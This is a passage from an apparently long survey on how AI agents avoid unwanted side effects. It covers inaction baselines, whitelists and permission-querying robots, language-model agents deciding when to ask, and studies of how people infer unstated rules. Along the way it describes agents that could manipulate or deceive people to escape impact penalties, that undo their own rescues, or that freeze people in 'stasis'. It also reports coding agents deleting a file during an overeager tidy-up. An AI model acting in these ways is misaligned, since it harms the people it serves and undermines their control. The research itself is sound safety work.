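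In the first room, the belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish, because the starting state can't be restored once the person eats the sushi. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

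In the second room, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so once the agent has rescued it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can end these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

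A third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoids both problems. At each step, the agent compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing instead of its latest action. It receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the time of the rescue, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue later.

But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the agent's earlier action is part of the baseline, so the vase is broken in both of the states being compared. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more. The vase breaks in only one of these predictions, and the agent receives a penalty for the difference.

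| Baseline | Gives a reason to take the sushi away | Gives a reason to put the rescued vase back | Counts a vase that breaks later because the agent put it on the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | Yes |

Without these predictions, a whitelist would have to forbid putting a vase on the belt. A commenter on Turner's next post pointed out that this prohibition would be wrong in a vase factory, where the belt carries each vase to the next stage of production. The designer would have to know where the belt goes before deciding whether to allow the action.

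### People who respond to the agent

The inaction baseline protects the person at the sushi belt, who would eat the sushi whether or not the agent acted, but not people who do something new because of the agent. Suppose the robot delivers a sealed box and the recipient cuts it open. If the robot had done nothing, no box would have arrived. Unless the whitelist allows a sealed box to become an open one, the robot is penalized when the recipient opens it and can avoid the penalty by preventing that. In reply to Krakovna, Turner argued that the inaction baseline accounts only for how people would have acted without the agent, and that people also want to be free to respond to what the agent does.

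Turner tried to solve this two weeks after the first post, in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018). Let π_M be the agent's plan, π_H what people do, and ∅ inaction. The simple version of the inaction baseline charges the agent for

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

which means every effect that occurs when the agent carries out its plan but not when it does nothing. Turner first changed the second term. In the simulation without the agent, people would act as though they had seen it carry out its plan. This works if their responses are possible either way. Turner's counterexample is an agent that pushes a vase to the left, after which a person decides to break it. If the person could reach the vase only because of the push, they can't break it in the simulation, so the agent still pays for their decision.

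The final version divides the plan into steps. For each step, the agent runs one simulation where it stops just after that step and one where it stops just before it. The agent is penalized for an effect that occurs only in the first simulation, provided that the effect also occurs when the agent carries out the whole plan. Without this condition, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for breaking it, because the vase would have broken if the agent had stopped right after the push. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people.

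Turner concluded that this version penalizes the agent for its own effects and not for other people's. This is true only if the comparison leaves out the person's later choices, for example by having the simulated person stop acting when the agent does. If the simulated person responds to the push, the vase breaks only in the simulation that includes the push, and the agent is penalized again.

Penalizing the agent for people's responses gives it a reason to restrain them, but leaving those responses out of the penalty gives it a reason to manipulate them. The agent could then avoid the penalty by threatening or deceiving people into causing its side effects. Turner saw no way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase under threat from one who freely decides to, without first judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

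The commenter who raised the conveyor-belt example doubted that this trade-off was unavoidable. They argued that preventing people from acting is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for people's responses might learn not to influence them. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

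Turner suspected that a better solution, if there was one, might resemble the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the people who contributed to it. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) has since applied a related idea to warehouse robots that first plan their tasks independently. A monitor calculates the total penalty for the side effects of their combined plans. A second program then gives each robot a share of the blame by simulating alternatives in which that robot behaves differently. This method divides responsibility among robots whose plans a designer can change, which is easier than deciding how much to penalize an agent for a person's free choice.

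### Whether whitelisting avoids offsetting

In his first post, Turner claimed that a whitelist does not cause offsetting. There is good reason to believe this for the rescued vase. Because the entries are directed, the agent is penalized when a vase becomes shards, but not when a vase that would have broken stays whole. The rescue adds no unlisted change, so putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for other penalties. With the inaction baseline, offsetting occurs only if the agent is penalized for taking the vase off the belt.

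Krakovna wasn't convinced that this solves the problem, because a rescue has further consequences. The owner might fill the vase with water, spill some and stain the table. If the whitelist doesn't allow a clean table to become a stained one, the agent expects to be penalized for the stain. It can avoid the penalty by letting the vase break after collecting its reward. To remove this incentive, the designer would have to list all the important long-term consequences of success, which Krakovna thought would be hard.

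Turner attributed the problem to clinginess. If an agent cures people of a disease, they will go on to break things that would otherwise have stayed whole. If the agent isn't penalized for what they break, it has no reason to undo the cure. If it is penalized, Turner expected it to cure them and then keep them in stasis. Both arguments can be right. Offsetting disappears if the agent isn't penalized for what happens after a rescue, but Turner's method of removing those penalties gives the agent a reason to manipulate people.

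### From lists of changes to the ability to reach goals

In September 2018, Turner proposed a measure without a list of effects, called attainable utility preservation. It defines impact as a change in how well the agent could pursue a range of goals. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues writes the measure as

*d*_AU(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |*V*ᵣ(*s*′ₜ) − *V*ᵣ(*s*ₜ)|

The sum is over a set 𝓡 of reward functions, which may be unrelated to the task. *V*ᵣ(*s*) is the most reward of type *r* that the agent could collect from state *s*. An action has a high impact if it makes many of these rewards easier or harder to obtain.

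Turner illustrates this with an agent that can paint the floor by knocking over a bucket of paint, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The set contains four goals: having the floor painted, having it unpainted, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes one of the four unattainable, for an impact of 1/4. Entering the closet makes two unattainable, because the agent can no longer reach the paint or leave, for an impact of 1/2. Turner sets each penalty at twice the impact. If a painted floor is worth 1 point, the agent would gain 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 by painting it and lose 1 point by entering the closet, so it paints the floor and stays outside.

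Krakovna and colleagues had developed a similar measure, relative reachability. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each one has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

*d*_RR(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

S is the set of all states, and *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. This penalty counts only losses, while Turner's also counts gains. Both avoid a problem with simpler penalties for making the baseline unreachable, which are the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

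Neither measure requires anyone to decide which changes are acceptable, so the designer can no longer exempt a particular change. The agent breaks eggs to make an omelette only if the omelette's reward exceeds the penalty for breaking them. An unmentioned object is protected only to the extent that damaging it affects the goals or states used to calculate the penalty.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended attainable utility preservation from small toy environments to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbors. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated reward was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, and it required modestly more computation.

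Also in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. On its own, this reward gave the agent an incentive to stop people from making those tasks harder. The researchers therefore used a default policy, such as doing nothing, as a baseline and excluded tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had followed it. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when the outcome of every action is certain.

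Turner came to think that it was a mistake to explain impact in terms of object classes. Losing one's keys, being locked in a room and losing much of one's memory are serious events that need not change what any object is. Conversely, rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change a great deal without mattering to anyone.

In a later note on his website, Turner also rejects the post's assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He now compares a reward to a learning rate, because it determines how strongly each experience changes the agent. On this view, penalizing broken vases in training makes an agent less likely to repeat the behavior that broke them, but doesn't necessarily make it want to avoid unlisted changes. Whether it would spare a lamp it had never seen would depend on what it had learned from the vases. The argument about clinginess still applies to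 an agent that plans ahead to maximize the modified reward, but an agent merely trained with that reward might never learn to lock a vase away from a child.

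## Treating unlisted changes as forbidden until a person allows them

An agent that is only penalized for unlisted changes will still make one if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, ruled this out with an agent that never changes anything without its user's permission but can ask for more permissions.

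### Free, locked and unknown features

In their model, a state is a list of features and their values, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and whether the carpet is clean. The agent sorts the features into three sets:

- free features, which it knows it may change
- locked features, which it knows it must not change
- unknown features, about which the user has told it nothing

If the task is to turn off a switch, the robot can infer that its own location and the switch are free to change. The user may also have told it not to touch a certain vase. The robot often doesn't know whether boxes, doors and carpets are free or locked. For the user, every feature is either free or locked, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot never mistakes a free feature for a locked one or the reverse.

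The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. This is a restrictive default, with the free features as its whitelist. The agent still uses the locked set to determine which questions not to ask.

### A linear program with forbidden states

Zhang and colleagues find the agent's best policy with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its variables are occupancy measures. The occupancy *x*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, where each later step counts less by a factor γ. The program is

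maximize Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to two constraints:

1. Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) = γ Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + δ(*s*′, *s*₀), for every state *s*′
2. *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0, for every action *a* and every state *s* in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

Here *r* is the reward, *T* gives the transition probabilities, and δ is 1 if *s*′ is the starting state *s*₀ and 0 otherwise. The sum on the left of constraint 1 is over the actions *a*′, and the other sums are over all states and actions. Constraint 1 makes the agent act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there, counting the start as one arrival. A solution gives a policy that takes each action in a state with probability proportional to the occupancy of that state-action pair.

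In the vase room from earlier, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot follows the straight route. The occupancy is 1 in the starting cell, 0.9 in the next and 0.81 in the vase's cell, where the vase is broken. If the vase is an unknown feature, constraint 2 requires the last occupancy to be 0, so no solution can include this route.

The zero constraint rules out any action that might lead to a forbidden state, however small the chance, because taking the action even once gives that state a positive occupancy under constraint 1. For example, the robot can't take an action with a one-in-a-million chance of dirtying an unknown carpet. Like the whitelist formula for changes, the zero constraint also rules out lifting an unknown vase and putting it back.

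### Which features are worth asking about

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The room has a carpet, three boxes and three doors, and all seven features are unknown. Door 1 is open, and doors 2 and 3 are closed. The robot has four routes worth considering, from fastest to slowest:

- cross the carpet, which gets it dirty
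- go through door 1, move box 1 and open door 2
- go through door 1, move box 2 and open door 2
- go through door 1, walk around all the boxes and open door 2

Asking the user about all seven features would be tedious. A feature is relevant only if the robot's best policy would change it under some combination of answers. Zhang and colleagues call a policy "dominating" if it is best under some combination of answers.

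Seven features can be free or locked in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but the algorithm doesn't have to solve the linear program for each combination. It starts by assuming that every unknown feature is free and finds the best policy. It then locks features that this policy changes, finds the next policy, and continues until no new features appear. It skips a combination if an earlier result already gives the answer. In this room, it only needs to solve the program five times.

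| Features assumed locked | Best policy | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move box 1 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None exists | None |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Walk around the boxes | Door 2 |

The carpet, boxes 1 and 2, and door 2 are therefore relevant. The robot never needs to ask about box 3 or door 3, because no answer would lead it to change them. The search can still require 2ⁿ solutions for *n* relevant features, but irrelevant features don't increase this number.

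### Choosing a question by its worst case

Suppose the user has said that the robot may open door 2 but must not dirty the carpet. The robot can now reach the switch by walking around the boxes, the slowest of the four routes. The 2018 paper is mainly about this situation, in which the robot knows a safe policy and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. The robot can ask about up to *k* features at once, as in Zhang and colleagues' example "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?", and the user answers separately for each.

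The robot picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. A question's regret is the value the robot loses by asking it instead of the best alternative, given what the user would allow. Suppose the route that moves box 1 takes 10 steps, the one that moves box 2 takes 12, and walking around takes 15. If the robot can ask about only one box and asks about box 1, the worst case is that only box 2 is movable, for a regret of 15 − 12 = 3. If it asks about box 2, the worst case is that only box 1 is movable, for a regret of 15 − 10 = 5, so it should ask about box 1.

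The choice is less obvious when a route needs several permissions. In an example adapted from the researchers' slides, the robot may ask about two of three carpets. It can cross carpet 1 and then either cross carpet 2 at no cost or go around it at a cost of 1. Alternatively, it can cross carpet 3 at a cost of 10 or avoid all the carpets at a cost of 20.

| Carpets in the question | Worst case: the user would allow only | Value lost |
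|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Carpet 3 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| 2 and 3 | Carpets 1 and 2 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| 1 and 3 | Carpets 1 and 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

A greedy method adapted from earlier research on recommendations starts with the policy that would gain the most and builds a question from the features that policy changes. Here the question covers carpets 1 and 2, which risks losing 10 points. The best question leaves out carpet 2, because permission to cross it would save only 1 point.

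Comparing every possible question takes too long when many features are relevant, so Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MMRQ-*k*, skips questions that cannot be best. Suppose there are many routes, each crossing a different carpet, and the robot can ask about two carpets. The algorithm only has to consider the carpets on the best three routes, no matter how many other routes there are. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finds a question with the smallest worst-case regret.

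### The test with ten carpets

Each of the test's 1,500 trials used a 6×6 grid with ten carpets in random places. The robot started in one corner, had to reach a switch in the opposite corner, and could ask one question before moving. Carpet cells carried no penalty, while each other cell carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot generally preferred carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed at least one safe route.

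Zhang and colleagues scored each question on a scale where 0 is the smallest possible worst-case regret and 1 is the regret of a useless question. MMRQ-*k* always scored 0, as proved, and was much faster than checking every question about the relevant carpets. The greedy method was faster still and often found the best question when *k* was small, but it did worse as *k* grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the question could cover nearly every carpet, choosing at random also did well.

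The score measures only the worst case, which favors an algorithm designed to minimize it. The researchers therefore also measured the expected regret, assuming that the user would allow each change with a fixed probability. MMRQ-*k* still did better than the greedy method except when this probability was very high or very low.

They also tried features the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end, such as a door it must close again. This relaxes the zero constraint but gives the robot more to ask about. The greedy method used both parts of its question on door 2, asking whether the robot could open it and whether it could leave it open. MMRQ-*k* asked about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

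A poor question never makes this robot unsafe, since the linear program still forbids every change that the user hasn't allowed. The designer can therefore use approximations to choose questions in large environments, though the robot may then miss a better route.

### When every route needs permission

In the switch example, before the user has answered any questions, the restrictive default makes the task infeasible because the robot has no safe way to reach the switch. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) studied this situation in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user that it cannot achieve the goal safely.

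The linear program needs an extra constraint to detect infeasibility, because a robot that never moves satisfies the other two. The new constraint requires the total occupancy of the goal states to reach a set minimum. After each answer, the robot can solve the program twice:

- If a solution exists with the remaining unknown features locked, the robot has a safe policy.
- If no solution exists even with the remaining unknown features free, no safe policy exists.

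In the switch example, the robot has a safe policy if the user lets it either dirty the carpet or open door 2. If the user refuses both, the robot can stop without asking about the boxes.

The same procedure would help the delivery robot whose bare-floor route was blocked by a bookcase. Each remaining route breaks the vase, crosses the rug or moves the chair, so one permission is enough. To ask as few questions as possible, the robot should ask first about the change the user is most likely to allow. If that change is moving the chair, the robot may take the eight-step route without finding out whether it could take the six-step route across the rug. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their 2018 method to look for improvements if the robot can ask more questions.

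### An example with three features

The order of the questions matters because a robot may need several permissions for one route. In an example from the 2020 paper, both routes to the goal change feature 1. The upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower route also changes feature 3. A fourth unknown feature is irrelevant. We can think of feature 1 as a door on both routes, and of features 2 and 3 as carpets, one on each route. The door has a 0.5 chance of being free to change, and each carpet has a 0.6 chance.

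One simple rule is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of being safe, so the robot starts with either carpet, say the upper one. The best strategy, however, is to start with the door. The table shows every way the questions can go under each strategy.

| First question | Answers | Probability | Questions asked |
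|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Door locked | 0.50 | 1 |
| Door | Door free, upper carpet free | 0.30 | 2 |
| Door | Door free, upper carpet locked, lower carpet free | 0.12 | 3 |
| Door | Door free, both carpets locked | 0.08 | 3 |
| Upper carpet | Upper carpet free, then either answer about the door | 0.60 | 2 |
| Upper carpet | Both carpets locked | 0.16 | 2 |
| Upper carpet | Upper carpet locked, lower carpet free, then either answer about the door | 0.24 | 3 |

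Starting with the door takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with the carpet takes 0.76 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.24. The chance that any safe route exists is only 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, and a locked door immediately rules one out. The simple rule accounts only for finding a safe route, so it leaves out the value of a refusal.

### Balancing success against proof of failure

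Zhang and colleagues' algorithm lists the unknown features that each route changes, here {door, upper carpet} and {door, lower carpet}. Once the robot knows that each set contains a locked feature, it can conclude that no safe policy exists. The algorithm also lists the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were locked, here {door} and {upper carpet, lower carpet}. The robot has a safe policy once it knows that each of these blocking sets contains a free feature.

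A feature's score is its chance of being free times the share of remaining blocking sets that contain it, plus its chance of being locked times the share of remaining routes that change it. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each carpet scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore correctly asks about the door first.

This score works badly if one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the door has a 0.9 chance of being free and each carpet only 0.1. The door still scores higher, 0.55 against 0.5, and asking about it first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the carpets first takes 2.09, because there is only a 17 percent chance of a safe route and the answers about the carpets will probably prove that there isn't one. A second scoring method finds this order by estimating how likely each outcome is and how many more questions it would take to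 establish it.

The paper's formula for finding blocking sets is too narrow because it accepts only sets that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose three routes cross carpets 1 and 2, carpets 2 and 3, and carpets 1 and 3. Locking any two carpets blocks all three routes, but each pair includes both carpets on one of the routes, so the formula finds no blocking sets. The algorithm takes an empty list to mean that a safe policy exists, but solving the linear program would expose the mistake before the robot moved. The formula should accept every minimal set that shares at least one feature with each route.

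### Tests with 10 to 40 carpets

The main test used 6×6 grids with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets. Each carpet had its own randomly chosen probability of being free, and each point on the graphs covers 200 trials. Both scoring methods needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, and fewer than the simpler rules.

With 14 carpets, finding the best strategy exactly took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than the scoring methods took. An exact planner has to consider whether each relevant feature is free, locked or still unknown. With 14 relevant features, that makes 3¹⁴ combinations, or nearly 4.8 million.

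In further trials with 14 carpets, the researchers varied how likely the user was to agree. A rule that searched only for a safe policy did well when agreement was likely, and one that searched only for proof of failure did well when it was unlikely. The two combined scores stayed close to the best strategy throughout. Exact planning was impossible in a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets, so the researchers compared the methods with an oracle. The oracle had every answer in advance and asked only the questions needed to establish the outcome. The second scoring method came closest to the oracle's performance.

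### What the method takes for granted

These tests used simulated users who always answered correctly. The method also assumes that someone has given the robot a suitable list of features and that the user understands them. The robot needs a complete model of how its actions affect each feature, and the 2020 version also needs the probability that each one is free. A proof that no safe policy exists holds only for this model, so if the model leaves out a side entrance, the robot may give up on a task it could have done safely.

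Zhang and colleagues assume that permissions are independent, so a robot allowed to move one box learns nothing about whether it may move the others, whereas a person would usually generalize. The researchers suggest treating the boxes as a single feature if the designer knows that the same answer applies to all of them.

In his exchange with Krakovna, Turner compared this approach with his own whitelist penalty. He liked that it guarantees obedience to the whitelist, but he doubted that designers could list the features of a real environment. For example, a robot that may open an interior door still needs a way to determine whether a slightly ajar door counts as open. He also found it odd to ask designers to list every possible effect while assuming that users can't say which effects are acceptable. One reasonable answer is that a designer can list the features once for many users, whose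 preferences differ. But the number of features grows very quickly with the complexity of the environment.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, similarly object that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints. The restrictive default partly answers this objection, because it locks any feature the user forgot to mention, provided the feature is in the model.

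Turner's other objection was that the robot would do anything to prevent an unknown effect, since no reward can outweigh a constraint. This is a more extreme form of clinginess. If the vase near the playing child were an unknown feature and the robot's model included the child, the robot would have to prevent the breakage no matter how much reward it lost. If it couldn't, the linear program would have no solution. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only the robot changes the features.

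In *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, a Cambridge seminar announcement, Garriga Alonso (2018) called the 2018 method reasonably efficient but doubted that the human feedback it needs would scale well. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, point out that the robot stops if side effects are unavoidable, even if the user would prefer it to finish with as little damage as possible. A user might accept some dirt on a rug if avoiding the rug would take ten times as long. They also propose that a person make small changes to the environment, such as covering the carpet with a protective sheet. This could make a task feasible without any new permission.

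### Asking from a permissive starting point

An agent can also start with a permissive default and ask questions to find prohibitions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot initially assumes that none of its actions has harmful side effects. It groups similar states and asks most often about groups where earlier answers showed that it was wrong. It also chooses what kind of feedback to request, such as approval of an action or a demonstration of a safe one. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' robot, it then generalizes from the answers to states it hasn't asked about.

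Some of these question formats contain their own small restrictive default. If a person interrupts the robot and corrects its action, the robot treats every other action in that state as unacceptable.

In four simulated environments, this method reduced side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, but it sometimes raised the cost of completing the task. In a city where the robot could damage grass, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from about 36 to 49. As in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers simulated the answers and assumed they were accurate. When the robot has no questions left, any harm it has failed to predict remains allowed, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot would still treat it as forbidden.

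### How rarely an agent can ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how many questions an agent must ask to stay safe when a single mistake can be irreparable. In each round, the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximize the product of these chances. Even a 99 percent chance per round leaves about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 rounds.

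"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its regret compared with the mentor can approach zero over time.

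*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses something close to a whitelist of examples. The agent asks a mentor for help in certain situations, including when it has no record of the mentor taking the action the agent intends to take in a sufficiently similar state. It asks less often as this record grows, provided that new situations resemble old ones.

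### Language models that must decide when to ask

Zhang and colleagues' robot can always identify which features are unknown, but a language model that manages someone's files or calendar usually has only a short instruction and has to work out what the instruction leaves open. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified if it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated.

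*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 such situations. In some pairs of scenarios, the proposed action was the same, such as moving a meeting, but one user had asked for it and the other had only asked the model to check the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction didn't request the action, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. In these judgments, the models came close to a restrictive default. Among three computer-science students who judged the same cases, votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 percent.

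All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the tasks with simulated tools, in 48 scenarios, than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two tests differed in several ways, so Pochampally could not determine the cause.

When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, the three models in a follow-up test were right at least 97 percent of the time. This result is a good reason to state the default explicitly, but it is weaker evidence of how a model behaves without such a policy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about test design, because a model that reads the limits of its authority in the prompt no longer has to infer them. In one of the paper's examples, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up, and three deleted an old configuration file.

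An agent that checks with the user has to ask a question that the user's answer can settle. Pochampally replied to the models' questions with a fixed approval, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted 97.5 percent of the time when they had simply asked for permission, but only a third of the time when they had asked about timing, because a yes didn't tell them when to act. Zhang and colleagues' robot avoids this problem by asking only whether it may change a particular feature.

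## How people read what a list of rules leaves out

The agents in the previous section ask about what their instructions leave open, but people learning new rules often guess what the author meant by not mentioning something. A default serves the author only if it matches that meaning. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested which closure principle people infer, liberty (the permissive default) or residual prohibition (the restrictive default). They predicted that people taught prohibitions would infer liberty and that people taught permissions would infer residual prohibition, and several experiments supported this.

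### The rules of mice

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the central experiment with 80 adults recruited online. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the others the rules. The rule book has only two rules. Half the participants read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that both visits were forbidden. Everyone then rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn, has to, or must not. Another 40 adults answered the same questions after reading that mice must visit the red and yellow barns.

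| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two duties | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

No rule mentions the green barn, yet the average permissibility rating was almost four points higher after prohibitions than after permissions.

In two earlier experiments by Gaus and Nichols (*Moral Learning in the Open Society*, 2017), with 114 and 49 participants, people taught prohibitions reliably tended to assume that anything the rules left out was allowed, but the answers of people taught permissions did not differ significantly from chance. The two groups did differ sharply in a later experiment with 93 participants. Learning prohibitions therefore seems to lead people to assume that everything else is allowed somewhat more reliably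 than learning permissions leads them to assume that everything else is forbidden.

### Pedagogical sampling with ten actions

*Closure*, a chapter of Shaun Nichols's book *Rational Rules*, explains these inferences through pedagogical sampling, an idea that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put into mathematical form. A helpful teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion. The learner knows this, and works out which rules would have made the teacher pick those examples:

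P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) · P(*h*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the rules, *d* is what the teacher says, and P(*h*) is the probability the learner gave *h* before hearing *d*. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors helpful examples. At α = 0, the teacher ignores helpfulness.

Suppose a teacher knows which of ten actions are allowed and which are forbidden, and can list either everything forbidden or everything allowed. A helpful teacher gives whichever list is shorter. If the teacher says only that actions 1 and 2 are forbidden, the other eight could be allowed or forbidden in 2⁸ = 256 ways, but the teacher would have given this list in only one of them. If action 3 were also forbidden, it would have been on the list. If nine actions were forbidden, the teacher would have named the one that was allowed. The learner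 can therefore conclude that the other eight actions are allowed. By the same reasoning, if the teacher says only that actions 1 and 2 are allowed, the learner can conclude that the other eight are forbidden.

This conclusion depends on the teacher being helpful. Suppose the teacher instead picked two of the ten actions at random and reported their status. There are 45 possible pairs, so the chance of hearing about actions 1 and 2 would be 1/45 under each of the 256 possibilities. The report would give the learner no reason to prefer one possibility over another.

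On the farm, if exactly two barns are open, the two lists are equally long, so the older mouse can't choose between them by length alone. But if the green barn were open along with the red and yellow ones, the mouse could have taught a single rule against the blue barn. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants gave this kind of reason. One expected that if mice had to stay out of the green barn, the book would contain a rule against it.

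### Mixed lists and harmful actions

People who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that actions the rules didn't mention were allowed. In the experiment with 93 participants, their answers were much closer to those of people taught only prohibitions than to those of people taught only permissions.

When a list contains both a permission and a prohibition, pedagogical sampling doesn't obviously predict that people will treat unlisted actions as allowed. If everything unlisted is allowed, the teacher didn't need to state the permission, and if everything unlisted is forbidden, the teacher didn't need to state the prohibition. The list favors neither reading, so people probably start out inclined to assume that unlisted actions are allowed.

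Researchers dispute where that preference comes from. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, treats closure as part of an innate moral grammar, whereas Nichols argues that people can learn it from how others teach them rules. The barn results count against a principle that people apply regardless of phrasing, but they also fit an innate leaning that evidence can outweigh. Showing how children could learn liberty doesn't establish that they do learn it that way. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, accepts much of Nichols's account but thinks it relies too heavily on parents telling children the rules. Parents forbid lying without listing the exceptions, and May thinks children learn many of these by seeing which lies people punish.

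Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less inclined to infer that an unlisted action was allowed when it could do harm. This result fits well with the advice of Olson and colleagues to choose a default based on how sensitive an act is.

### Lists of duties

A task is usually a duty, such as "deliver the box", so the closest match to someone reading a bare goal is the group of 40 adults who read that mice must visit two barns. They did not consider the green barn forbidden, but their average permissibility rating of 4.02 was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the largest possible on this scale, so many participants must have answered near one end or the other.

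Stegall and colleagues gave children aged four to six a simpler version, with "okay" and "have to" in place of "permissible" and "obligatory". The published results cover 103 children:

- After two permissions, 68 percent said that it was not okay for Marky to enter the green barn, which narrowly missed statistical significance.
- After two prohibitions, 71 percent said that it was okay.
- After two duties, 70 percent said that it was not okay, the opposite of how adults leaned.

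Among children taught prohibitions, older children were more likely to infer liberty. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which appears to report the finished study with 120 children, found that children taught prohibitions remained restrictive until age five. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce norms strictly and tend to confuse what someone ought to do with what they can do. They also warn that adults' tendency to infer liberty may reflect Western individualism, and that adults in cultures with tighter norms might read a list of duties more as the children did.

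The formula F *goal* from the section on temporal logic states one duty and allows everything else. When people were given only duties, the adults were divided over whether everything else was allowed, and most of the children rejected that interpretation.

### When the language's default contradicts the phrasing

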